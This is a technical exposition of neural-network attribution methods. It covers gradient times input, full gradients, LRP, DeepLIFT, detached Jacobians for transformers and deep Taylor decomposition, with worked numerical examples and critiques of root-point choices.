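For any $k \geq 0$, $\max(kz, 0) = k\max(z, 0)$, and a weighted sum without a bias scales in the same way. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases therefore doubles the output of every unit in the first layer, then in the second, and so on up to the score. In general $f(kx) = k f(x)$, which makes the network a *homogeneous* function of degree 1. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then gives the result. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove it by stretching the input by a tiny fraction $\eta$:

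$$f(x) + \eta f(x) = f\big((1+\eta)x\big) = f(x) + \eta \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The first equality is homogeneity and the second is the first-order expansion at $x$, which has no remainder because such a small step stays in the same linear region. Cancelling $f(x)$ and dividing by $\eta$ leaves

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

wherever the gradient exists.

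The identity can also be derived by expanding around points that approach a root. The all-zero input is a root of any such network, but the gradient is usually undefined there because many linear regions meet at that point. Shrinking $x$ towards zero does not change the sign of any unit's weighted sum, so the whole segment from $x$ to zero, excluding zero itself, lies in one linear region. Expanding around $tx$, for a small positive $t$, therefore gives a constant term of $t f(x)$ and a contribution of $(1-t)\,x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ from each input, with no remainder. As $t$ goes to zero, the constant vanishes and the contributions become gradient times input.

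For example, the function $2\max(x_1 + x_2,\, 0) - \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0)$ has a score of 9 at $(3, 2)$. Both units are on, so the gradient is $(1, 3)$, and multiplying each input by its gradient gives 3 and 6, which add up to 9.

The split between the inputs can be unstable even when the total is exact. The point $(2, 2)$ lies on the border where the second unit switches, and the score there is 8. Near this point, the products are close to 2 and 6 on one side of the border and close to 4 and 4 on the other.

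The identity also depends on which input value is coded as zero. Suppose we subtract 1 from both inputs, so that $(3, 2)$ becomes $(2, 1)$. To compute the same score, the network now needs a bias in its first unit. The gradient is still $(1, 3)$, but the products are 2 and 3, and their sum is 4 less than the score. This matters for images because programs often shift pixel values so that zero means an average grey instead of black. A black pixel contributes nothing under one coding and may contribute a great deal under the other, even though the model's decisions are the same.

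### What a bias changes

Take a single unit with a bias of −2,

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 3x_1 + x_2 - 2),$$

at the input $(1, 1)$. The unit is on, the gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the products are 3 and 1. They add up to 4, but the score is 2. The missing −2 is the bias.

The all-zero input is a root here too, since $\max(0, -2) = 0$, but that is not enough for the identity to hold. It fails because the unit switches off between the input and zero. On the ray $(t, t)$ the weighted sum is $4t - 2$, so the switch happens at $t = 0.5$, halfway to zero. Gradient times input extends the formula for the input's region, $3x_1 + x_2 - 2$, all the way to zero, where the formula gives −2 and the function gives 0. If the switching point $(0.5, 0.5)$ is the base point instead, the slopes from the input's side give contributions of 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the score.

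The products add up to the score if and only if the linear formula for the input's region has no constant term. Networks without biases always meet this condition. In a network with biases, the constant combines biases from many units and changes from region to region. The earlier two-unit function $2\max(x_1 + x_2 - 2,\, 0) - \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0)$ has a constant of −4 at $(3, 2)$, so the products total 9 while the score is 5.

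### Giving the biases their own terms

Srinivas and Fleuret respond to the shortfall by reporting the biases alongside the inputs. A bias behaves like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and with these extra inputs the network has no biases left, so the identity applies again. For a network with biases $b_1, \dots, b_F$ it becomes

$$f(x; b) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

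In the one-unit example, the score's derivative with respect to the bias is 1, so the bias term is −2 and the total is $3 + 1 - 2 = 2$. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradients and the bias terms together the *full gradients*.

The bias terms can be large. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's values using averages stored during training, and these shifts act as biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. They extend the decomposition to smooth activation functions by replacing each function with its tangent at the current value and counting the tangent's constant as another bias. The total is then exact for any network, but only because "bias" now includes whatever the input-gradient terms leave out.

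Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a saturated unit, $f(x) = a - \max(b - x,\, 0)$ with $a = b = 1$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input is zero too, although the score is 1. Full gradients assign 1 to the bias $a$ and 0 to $b$. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this to comparing with a base point, because the result of a comparison depends on the base point chosen. But the term for $a$ is the same at $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, so it doesn't explain why the score is higher at $x = 2$.

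A network has too many biases to read one by one. For convolutional networks, whose units are arranged in grids that correspond to the image, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a single heatmap called FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each grid to lie between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add the results. On ImageNet photographs, blacking out the lowest-ranked pixels changed the network's output less with FullGrad than with the four other methods they tried. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels from CIFAR-100 images and retrained the network, its accuracy fell most with FullGrad.

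These results provide little evidence about whether an exact total is useful, because taking absolute values and rescaling destroy it. A third test involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, which requires knowing which pixels count for and against each digit. FullGrad did not work well on this test, and a version that kept the signs did better on it but worse on the other two.

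### Two properties that one map cannot combine

Srinivas and Fleuret also proved a limit on saliency maps. They define a saliency map as any list of $D$ numbers, one per component of the input $x$, computed from $x$ and the model $f$. The limit concerns two properties.

- *Weak dependence*: within one linear region of a piecewise linear model, the map is the same for every $x$ and depends only on that region's weights and constant.
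- *Completeness*: some fixed function $\phi$ recovers the score from the map and the input, $\phi(S(x), x) = f(x)$, for every model and every input. In a second version, $\phi$ recovers $f(x) - f(x_0)$ from the maps at the input and at a base point $x_0$, together with the two points. In both versions $\phi$ must actually vary with the map.

This completeness is weaker than conservation, because $\phi$ can be any function, not just a sum. Even so, no saliency map has both properties for piecewise linear models in general.

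The proof for the first version counts parameters. Inside one region, the model has $D + 1$ parameters: $D$ weights and a constant. Under weak dependence, the map is a function of those parameters alone, and it has only $D$ entries, so two different linear formulas must share a map. Completeness would then require both formulas to give the same score at every point of the region, which is impossible because they differ. This argument requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, $D + 1$ real numbers could be encoded in $D$ by interleaving their digits. The second version fails similarly because the constants of the two regions generally do not cancel.

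The result has exceptions. Without biases, the plain gradient is constant within a region and its product with $x$ gives the score, so it has both properties. The second version of completeness is also attainable if the model is linear or if the input and the base point share a region. Srinivas and Fleuret regard these as corner cases. The result does not apply to full gradients because they consist of $D + F$ numbers instead of $D$.

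How serious this is depends on whether weak dependence is desirable. It is a natural requirement for sensitivity, but it seems wrong for contributions. Even in a linear model, an input's contribution grows with its deviation while the weights stay the same. Gradient times input fails weak dependence for the same reason.

Srinivas and Fleuret support their worry with a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. They apply integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a base point to the input and multiplies the average by the input's deviations from the base point. From a base point of zero, the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$, but 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$. They find this counter-intuitive because the score is more sensitive to $x_1$ at both points. Yet the score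 is more sensitive to $x_2$ along the first two thirds of the line from zero to $(1.5, 1.5)$, and an account of how the score rose from zero should probably reflect that.

Gradient times input gives 4.5 and 1.5 at the same point. Both pairs add up to exactly 6, the score, but a different input has the larger contribution in each.

### The same numbers from backward rules

Several other methods reproduce gradient times input under certain conditions. One is the simplest rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, from the 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues. It starts with the score at the output and works backwards. Each unit passes the fraction $w_i x_i / z$ of the amount it holds to input $i$, where $w_i x_i$ is that input's term in the unit's weighted sum and $z$ is the whole sum, including the bias. The rule is called the $\epsilon$-rule after the small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator,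 which prevents division by numbers close to zero.

Ancona and colleagues showed that this procedure amounts to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, which replaces the slope $g'(z)$ of each activation function $g$ with the ratio $g(z)/z$ of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. So in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the $\epsilon$-rule and gradient times input give the same contributions, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Ancona and colleagues credit earlier proofs of this to Shrikumar and colleagues and to Kindermans and colleagues, both in 2016.

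The equivalence also holds with biases, and the contributions from both methods then add up to a total that differs from the score by the same amount. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the equivalence only for ReLU networks without biases. This narrower condition is safer in practice, because some versions of the rule leave the bias out of the denominator. In the one-unit example, such a version gives contributions of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 3 and 1. Rules derived from other root points give different contributions again.

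For other activation functions, the ratio and the slope differ. A single tanh unit with a weight of 1 and an input of 2 has an output of 0.96. Its slope there is only 0.07, so gradient times input assigns the input 0.14. The ratio is 0.48, so the $\epsilon$-rule assigns it the full 0.96. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$. This is not true of the sigmoid, because its output at zero is 0.5. At $z = 0.01$ its ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the $\epsilon$-rule gave no meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid units, and they suspect that these huge ratios are the cause.

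DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, works with differences from a base point at every unit. In its simpler version the slope gives way to

$$\frac{g(z) - g(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the unit's weighted sum when the network processes the base point. If the base point is zero, the network has no biases and $g(0) = 0$, every $\bar{z}$ is zero and the ratio is again $g(z)/z$. Under these conditions DeepLIFT agrees with the $\epsilon$-rule. If the activation functions are also ReLUs, both agree with gradient times input.

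With a bias, DeepLIFT can differ from gradient times input. For $\max(0,\, 3x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(1, 1)$, the weighted sum rises from −2 to 2 between the base point and the input, while the output rises from 0 to 2, so the ratio of the output's change to the sum's change is 0.5.

| Method | First input | Second input | Bias | Total (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, $\epsilon$-rule | 3 | 1 | none | 4 |
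| Full gradients | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT from zero | 1.5 | 0.5 | none | 2 |
| Expansion at the nearest root, $(0.4, 0.8)$ | 1.8 | 0.2 | none | 2 |

In the first three rows, the first input contributes three times as much as the second. For the nearest root, it contributes nine times as much, because that root lies closer to the input in the second coordinate.

### How a transformer breaks the identity

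DeepLIFT's contributions do not add up to the right total when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\max(x_1 - 1, 0) \cdot \max(x_2, 0)$, which has a score of 4 at $(3, 2)$. With zero as the base point and the ordinary product rule for the multiplication, DeepLIFT credits each input with the whole product, for a total of 8. The general form of Euler's theorem covers such cases. If $f(kx) = k^m f(x)$, gradient times input totals $m f(x)$. A plain product of two inputs has degree $m = 2$, so gradient times input counts it twice.

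A transformer, the architecture of most large language models, multiplies in this way at every layer. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector called an embedding, then mixes and transforms these vectors. Many openly available models have no biases in their linear layers, so the identity fails mainly because of three other operations.

*Normalisation* divides a vector by a measure of its own size. Doubling the vector doubles the divisor as well, so the output does not change and the degree is 0. The slopes of each output entry, multiplied by the vector's entries and added up, give zero, whatever the output is. (In practice they give almost zero, because programs add a small constant to the divisor.)

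*Gated units* multiply a value by a factor, the gate, that depends on the input. The Swish function, for example, is $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. At $z = 1$ its output is 0.731, but its slope is 0.928 because raising $z$ also increases the gate. Slope times input therefore exceeds the output by 0.197. The related unit SwiGLU multiplies a Swish output by a second weighted sum of the same input, which raises the degree towards 2.

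*Attention* replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over tokens. The weights depend on the tokens themselves, because they come from applying a softmax to scores computed from the tokens. A softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have the values 2 and 1, which also serve as their scores. The weights are then 0.731 and 0.269, and the average is 1.731. Raising the first value also increases its weight, so the slope of the average is 0.928 with respect to the first value and 0.072 with respect to the second. Multiplying each value by its slope gives 1.856 and 0.072, which add up to 1.928 rather than 1.731.

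### Freezing the factors

All three operations have the form $A(x)\,x$, an input-dependent factor multiplied by a term linear in the input. If we freeze the factor, treating it as a constant during differentiation, the derivative is $A(x)$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives the output exactly. In the examples, freezing gives a Swish slope of 0.731 and attention products of 1.462 and 0.269, which add up to 1.731. For Swish, the frozen gate equals $g(z)/z$, so freezing it has the same effect as the $\epsilon$-rule.

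Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this to whole language models. The model first processes a text as usual. At each normalisation the program marks the divisor as a constant, at each gated unit the gate, and at each attention step the softmax weights. (Software libraries have a "detach" operation for this, which leaves the computed values alone and only blocks the gradient.) It then differentiates the output vector with respect to every token's embedding. The matrix of derivatives of several outputs is called a Jacobian, and Golden calls this modified version the *detached Jacobian*. It consists of one matrix $J_i^+$ per token, and for an input text $x^*$ the output is

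$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^* .$$

Embeddings in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 numbers, so each of these matrices has 3,072 rows and columns. The model computes its scores for the next token from the output vector $y^*$. A candidate token's score is usually a fixed weighted sum of the entries of $y^*$. In that case, taking the same weighted sum of the entries of each $J_i^+ x_i^*$ gives the contribution of input token $i$, and these contributions add up to the score.

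Golden credits the idea to Mohan and colleagues (2019), who treated the divisor as a constant in networks that remove noise from images, and to Elhage and colleagues (2021), who froze the nonlinear terms in small transformers with only attention layers.

Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families, up to a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the detached Jacobian reproduced the output with a relative error of about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, gives errors below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as the precision of the arithmetic increases, as expected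 if the identity is exact and only rounding error remains.

The computation is feasible for short texts. For eight tokens, it took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B on a single graphics processor. For longer texts, Golden computes only the dominant directions of each matrix, so the reconstruction is no longer exact.

### An exact matrix for a single input

The tiny error confirms that the program froze the right factors, but it is weak evidence that the matrices explain the model, because many other matrices reproduce the output equally well. For instance, if the first token has the matrix $y^* x_0^{*\top} / \lVert x_0^* \rVert^2$ and all other tokens have zero matrices, the sum is still exactly $y^*$, but the whole output is attributed to the first token.

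The detached Jacobian is preferable to such a construction because it follows the model's own computation, but the contributions still depend on which factors are frozen. When two quantities are multiplied, the one that isn't frozen gets the credit, though the total is the same either way. Freezing the attention weights therefore credits a token for the information it passes on, but not for its part in deciding where attention goes. If a word matters mainly because it directs attention to another word, its contribution will be too small.

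Golden offers evidence beyond reconstruction. The dominant directions of the matrices often correspond to relevant words. For the Marin text in Llama 3.2 3B, which predicts "most", these words include "most" and "first" on the output side and "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side, though others have no clear relation to the text. In a pilot test, Golden took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and mixed its output into the processing of other texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the matrix carries information about the bridge. But the test used only one example from each of three models, and it is little evidence about whether the credit for single tokens is right.

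The detached Jacobian is also not the derivative of the model. Both versions of the paper state that each matrix is accurate only at the input for which Golden computed it. The first version still calls the models "locally linear", which suggests that the matrices hold for nearby inputs, while the revised version uses the term "pointwise" linearity. For example, doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, but multiplying the doubled vector by the frozen matrix doubles the output.

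In the toy attention example, raising the second value from 1 to 1.1 raises the average by 0.009. The true gradient predicts a rise of 0.007, and the frozen slope predicts 0.027. The frozen slope overestimates the rise because it ignores the change in weights. Raising the second value also moves weight towards the second token, which holds the average down because that token still has the lower value. For small changes the true gradient is more accurate, since its error shrinks with the square of the step, while the frozen slope's error shrinks only in proportion to the step.

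Golden argues that small changes matter less for language models, because their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary with nothing in between. That is fair, but replacing a word is a large change, and neither matrix is guaranteed to predict the effect of a large change accurately. If the second value jumps from 1 to 4, the average rises by 2.03. The true slope predicts a rise of 0.22 and the frozen slope predicts 0.81. The frozen slope happens to be closer here, but both miss most of the rise, which comes from attention moving to the second token.

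## Applying the expansion layer by layer

Expanding the whole score of the 2015 two-digit network at one nearest root left much of it unexplained, while expanding each neuron at its own root accounted for all of it. Montavon and colleagues call the neuron-by-neuron version *deep Taylor decomposition*. It works backwards from the output, splitting the score among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then each neuron's amount among the neurons that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. A neuron that feeds several others collects an amount from each of them and passes on the sum.

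### Why expand one neuron at a time

When the whole network is expanded at once, a useful root is hard to find. Montavon and other developers of the method pointed out in a 2019 overview that the gradient of a deep network is also noisy, even where its score is accurate. A single ReLU neuron avoids both problems because its roots have a short formula and its gradient is the same wherever the neuron is active.

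The 2015 paper also argues for working layer by layer because a network's layers handle different parts of the task. At the top, the procedure divides the score for "cat" among high-level features, without reference to pixels. By the time it reaches the bottom, most of the score has gone to neurons that respond to the part of the image with the cat, so each neuron's share only needs to be divided among a few nearby pixels. If every split preserves its total, the pixel contributions add up to the score.

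This is a loose justification for a mathematical method. Sixt and Landgraf, in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, contrast it with the Shapley value, which is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of four axioms. No comparable result singles out deep Taylor decomposition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, openly take the first-order expansion to be correct for a single neuron. They then extend it to networks while departing from it as little as possible, so much depends on whether it is correct for the single neuron.

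### The rule for one neuron

Take a ReLU neuron

$$f(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

and an input $x$ at which it is on. The relevant roots lie on the plane where the weighted sum plus the bias is zero and the neuron switches off. To pick one of them, choose a search direction $v$ and move from $x$ to $x - tv$, increasing $t$ until the point reaches the plane. This happens when

$$\sum_i w_i (x_i - t v_i) + b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{f(x)}{\sum_k w_k v_k}.$$

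The deviation of input $i$ from this root is $t v_i$. The slope is $w_i$ all the way to the plane, and Montavon and colleagues use the same slope at the root itself, where the ReLU strictly has none. The contribution of input $i$ is then

$$R_i = w_i\, t v_i = \frac{v_i w_i}{\sum_k v_k w_k}\, f(x).$$

For any direction that reaches the plane, the fractions add up to 1, so the contributions add up to the score. Different directions give different rules, and in the 2015 paper, the choice among them depends on the values the inputs can take.

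If the inputs can be any real numbers, the natural direction is straight down the slope, $v_i = w_i$. It leads to the nearest root and gives the *$w^2$-rule*:

$$R_i = \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}\, f(x).$$

Inside a network, the inputs to a neuron are usually the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative. The nearest root may have negative coordinates, and finding the nearest admissible one would mean solving an optimisation problem for every neuron. The *$z^+$-rule* avoids this by lowering the inputs that have positive weights towards zero and leaving the others where they are, so $v_i = x_i$ if $w_i > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ otherwise. At the end of this path only negative terms remain. The neuron must be off there if its bias is not positive, so the path crosses a root. With $w_i^+$ for the weight if it is positive and zero if it is not, the rule is

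$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i^+}{\sum_k x_k w_k^+}\, f(x).$$

Pixel values lie between a minimum $l_i \leq 0$ and a maximum $h_i \geq 0$. The *bounded-input rule*, or $z^{\mathcal{B}}$-rule, moves pixels with positive weights towards their minimum and pixels with negative weights towards their maximum. The contribution is then proportional to $w_i(x_i - l_i)$ for a positive weight and to $w_i(x_i - h_i)$ for a negative one, and neither product can be negative.

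When a neuron has a positive bias, the paths may not reach a root. Montavon and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron that receives part of the amount being redistributed, and that part therefore never reaches the pixels.

### Six answers for the same neuron

The neuron $\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ has a score of 4 at the input $(3, 1)$. For the bounded-input rule, we assume both inputs range from 0 to 4. The table also includes two rules that allow negative contributions. The $z$-rule moves straight towards the origin, with $v = x$. The gamma rule, from the 2019 overview, does the same but multiplies the step by $1 + \gamma$ for inputs with positive weights, with $\gamma = 1$ in this example.

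| Rule | Search direction | Base point | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ (nearest root) | $(2, -1)$ | $(1.4, 1.8)$ | 3.2 and 0.8 | 4 |
| Bounded inputs | $(3, -3)$ | $(1.67, 2.33)$ | 2.67 and 1.33 | 4 |
| $z^+$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 4 and 0 | 4 |
| Gamma | $(6, 1)$ | $(0.82, 0.64)$ | 4.36 and −0.36 | 4 |
| $z$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(0.6, 0.2)$ | 4.8 and −0.8 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | none | $(0, 0)$ | 6 and −1 | 5 |

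The gradient is $(2, -1)$ in every row, but the contribution of the second input is positive, zero or negative depending on the rule, because the deviation from the root point changes. The neuron's score falls as $x_2$ rises, so $x_2 = 1$ supports the score when the root value is 1.8, contributes nothing when it is 1, and counts against the score when it is 0.2.

The first five rows all satisfy conservation, so we can't use it to choose between them. If none of a neuron's weights are zero, every split that adds up to the score comes from some root. For example, the root $(-47, -95)$ gives contributions of 100 and −96.

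Limits on the inputs exclude such absurd roots, but more than one root can remain. The nearest root in the example has no negative coordinates, so it is allowed for a neuron fed by other ReLUs. It is also closer to the input than the root of the $z^+$-rule, but the $z^+$-rule still returns $(1, 1)$ because it only searches along its own path. The bounded-input rule also depends on limits that the input may never approach. Raising the upper limit on $x_2$ from 4 to 10 would change the contributions to 1.6 and 2.4, making the second input the more important one.

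The $z^+$-rule assigns zero contribution to any input with a negative weight. Setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the score from 4 to 5, but because its contribution is zero, the heatmap would not show that $x_2$ lowered the score.

### From one neuron to a deep network

In a network with one layer of ReLUs whose outputs add up to the score, each neuron's contribution is its output. No ReLU output can be negative, so the sum is zero only when every output is zero, and this is the only admissible root for the top layer. Each neuron then passes its contribution to the pixels by one of the rules above. Each neuron has its own root, so the final heatmap is not a comparison of the image with any single reference image.

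In a deeper network, the amount that a neuron receives from above is no longer its output. Montavon and colleagues need to know how this amount depends on the layer below before they can expand it. They assume that it has the form

$$R_j = x_j\, c_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the neuron's output (its activation) and $c_j$ is a positive factor that stays roughly constant when the activations change. Under this assumption $R_j$ is itself the output of a ReLU neuron, with all weights and the bias multiplied by $c_j$. Montavon and colleagues call it the "relevance neuron" in their 2017 tutorial. The rules for a single ReLU apply to it directly. Since $c_j$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each share, it cancels, so the program never has to calculate a root point.

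The 2016 paper supports the assumption by induction. At the output, the amount is the score itself, so the factor is 1. If the form holds for the neurons $j$ of one layer and they pass their amounts down by the $z^+$-rule, a neuron $i$ in the layer below receives $x_i c_i$ with

$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^+ R_j}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The activation $x_i$ affects $c_i$ mainly through sums over many neurons, so Montavon and colleagues argue that changing it barely changes $c_i$.

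A small example shows when this is reasonable. Suppose the score is $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ and the activations are 4 and 2. The score is 3, and the $z^+$-rule gives the neurons 2 and 1, so the factor for each is 0.5. If $x_1$ falls to 2, the score falls to 1 and the first neuron receives 0.5. Its factor is now 0.25, half of what the assumption requires. With 98 more neurons of activation 2 in the sum, the factor would be about 0.985 both before and after the change. But this argument covers a change in only one activation. Moving the layer below to a root point can change many at once, and then the sums may change considerably.

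In 2015, Montavon and colleagues also tried a more careful alternative, the min-max relevance model. They trained a small network of ReLUs to predict each neuron's amount from the activations below it, with biases that depend on the amounts in the layer above. The model's totals are only as accurate as these predictions. On a two-layer version of the two-digit network, with 400 ReLUs in each layer, its heatmaps were about as good as those from the training-free rules. For large networks, they therefore used the training-free rules, with the bounded-input rule in the first layer and the $z^+$-rule in all the others.

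Even on the one-layer network, the choice of rule visibly affected the heatmaps. The $w^2$-rule gave blurred heatmaps that did not line up perfectly with the digits. The bounded-input rule also gave blurred heatmaps, but they covered the digits completely and lined up with them. On eight photographs passed through CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the heatmaps covered whole objects, including both frogs in one picture, whereas sensitivity analysis put most of its weight on a few pixels. In some harder pictures, such as sheep against a background of the same colour, the method assigned much of the score to the background. In a comparison in the paper's supplement, the older rules of layer-wise relevance propagation needed different settings for different networks, but their heatmaps were sharper and gave less weight to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this difference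 for future work.

"Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition" counts the similarity between its heatmaps for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet as a strength. The similarity could mean that the two networks recognise objects in the same way, but it could also mean that the heatmaps depend only weakly on what each network has learned. Later work made the second explanation hard to dismiss.

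### Where the root points may lie

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2021 review, calls finding an appropriate root the main challenge of the method. The rules appear to remove this challenge by replacing the search with a formula. Sixt and Landgraf asked whether the expansion is valid at the roots the formula implies.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that the root must still lie in the same linear region as the input when the expansion is applied layer by layer. At any layer, admissible roots lie in the same linear region as the current activations, where the regions are those of the rest of the network from that layer to the output. The amount assigned to a neuron depends on the slopes of the layers above, so a root across a border where those slopes change is not admissible.

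This weakens one reason for expanding layer by layer, which is that the nearest root of the whole-network expansion can be too close to the input to be informative. Linear regions in deep networks tend to be small, so the admissible roots for single neurons must also be close to the current activations.

The training-free rules include no check that the condition holds. Their formula gives the point where one neuron's weighted sum reaches zero, but other neurons can switch on along the way to that point.

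Sixt and Landgraf tested how often the condition fails on a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLUs each. The weights were random and the biases were non-positive, as Montavon and colleagues had required. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the network's gradient at the input with its gradient at the root points. The test is lenient, because points with the same gradient can still lie in different regions. The theory requires all roots to have the input's gradient, but with the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1$, only 38.70% did. All four rules they tested fell short of this requirement.

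They also found that 13.85% of the gamma rule's roots gave exactly the same network output as the original input. A root is supposed to remove what the expansion explains, so these roots explain nothing about the output. Some of them may come from neurons whose amount is already zero, because the formula then returns the current activations as the root. Such roots trivially have the same gradient as the input, so the 38.70% would be even lower without them.

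The network was tiny and untrained. Sixt and Landgraf correctly reply that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general guarantee. They expect larger networks to do worse because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. But the test counts invalid roots without measuring how much they change the contributions, so it provides little evidence about the quality of a heatmap from a trained image classifier.

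### Fixed roots and moving roots

Suppose that all roots were admissible. The result would then depend on whether the roots move when the activations change. A network with two inputs shows why:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 2), \qquad f = \max(0,\ h_1 - h_2).$$

At the input $(3, 1)$, $h_1$ is 4, $h_2$ is 2 and the score is 2. The score is zero when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal, so $(h_1, h_2) = (2, 2)$ is a root for the top layer. Relative to this root, $h_1$ contributes 2 and $h_2$ contributes 0.

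One way to choose this root is to fix it at $(2, 2)$ for all nearby inputs. The contribution of $h_1$ is then $h_1 - 2$, or $2x_1 - x_2 - 3$ in terms of the inputs. The $z^+$-rule instead lowers $h_1$ until it equals $h_2$. The root is then $(h_2, h_2)$, which is also $(2, 2)$ here but moves whenever $h_2$ changes. The contribution of $h_1$ becomes $h_1 - h_2$, or $x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$. Both formulas give 2 at $(3, 1)$, but their slopes differ, and the next expansion uses the slopes.

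| Root for the top layer | Slopes of $h_1$'s contribution | Contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ (nearest root) |
|---|---|---|
| fixed at $(2, 2)$ | $(2, -1)$ | 1.6 and 0.4 |
| moving, $(h_2, h_2)$ | $(1, -2)$ | 0.4 and 1.6 |

Both rows have the same root and the same contributions for the hidden neurons, but the contributions of the two inputs are swapped. The training-free method gives 1.6 and 0.4 because it treats the contribution of $h_1$ as $h_1$ times a constant 0.5. A strict expansion at the same moving root gives 0.4 and 1.6. Assuming a constant factor therefore reverses the ranking of the two inputs in this network.

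Sixt and Landgraf prove general results for both cases. At each layer, the contribution of neuron $k$ is a slope times a deviation, $s_k (a_k - \tilde{a}_k)$, where $a_k$ is its activation, $\tilde{a}_k$ its value at the root and $s_k$ the slope of everything above with respect to $a_k$. Within a linear region $s_k$ is constant. If the root is fixed as well, the contribution changes with $a_k$ at the rate $s_k$, so each layer passes the network's own slopes down unchanged. At the bottom, with a root $\tilde{x}$ for the inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is

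$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

apart from any amount left over at the root. This is the ordinary expansion of the whole network, and with $\tilde{x} = 0$ it is gradient times input. The formula assumes one root $\tilde{x}$ for the whole input layer. If each first-layer neuron has a different one, the slopes are still the network's own, but they multiply different deviations.

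With fixed roots, the layer-by-layer procedure brings back the noisy gradient it was meant to avoid. Fixed roots are otherwise a natural choice, because a program needs to find only one root per linear region.

If the root moves, the contribution also changes by $-s_k$ times the movement of $\tilde{a}_k$. The theory hardly restricts this movement. In the example, the top-layer root can be any point $(r, r)$, where $r$ is a function of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that equals 2 at the current activations. By choosing how steeply $r$ changes, one can give the contribution of $h_1$ any slopes, and so divide the score of 2 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in any proportion. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that input-dependent roots can justify any explanation.

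This conclusion is about the theory and does not show that every rule derived from it gives bad heatmaps. But choosing roots involves more freedom than the usual choice of a base point, because the explanation of one input also depends on where the roots would be for slightly different inputs. It is hard to see how practical considerations could determine where those roots should be, and Montavon and colleagues do not discuss this.

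Smooth activation functions would remove the borders and the restriction on roots, but they would introduce higher-order derivatives. Each layer's contribution contains a derivative of the contribution above it, so expanding it requires a derivative of that derivative. These second derivatives are zero within a region of a ReLU network, but in a smooth network with $n$ layers, the procedure accumulates derivatives up to order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf note that nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave.

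### Why the later layers drop out

The study of roots began as an attempt to explain a finding by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) in *When Explanations Lie*. They examined eight methods that pass modified signals backwards through a network, including deep Taylor decomposition, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. They found that, for every method except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. With some of the rules, replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers would ruin the classifier but leave the heatmap unchanged.

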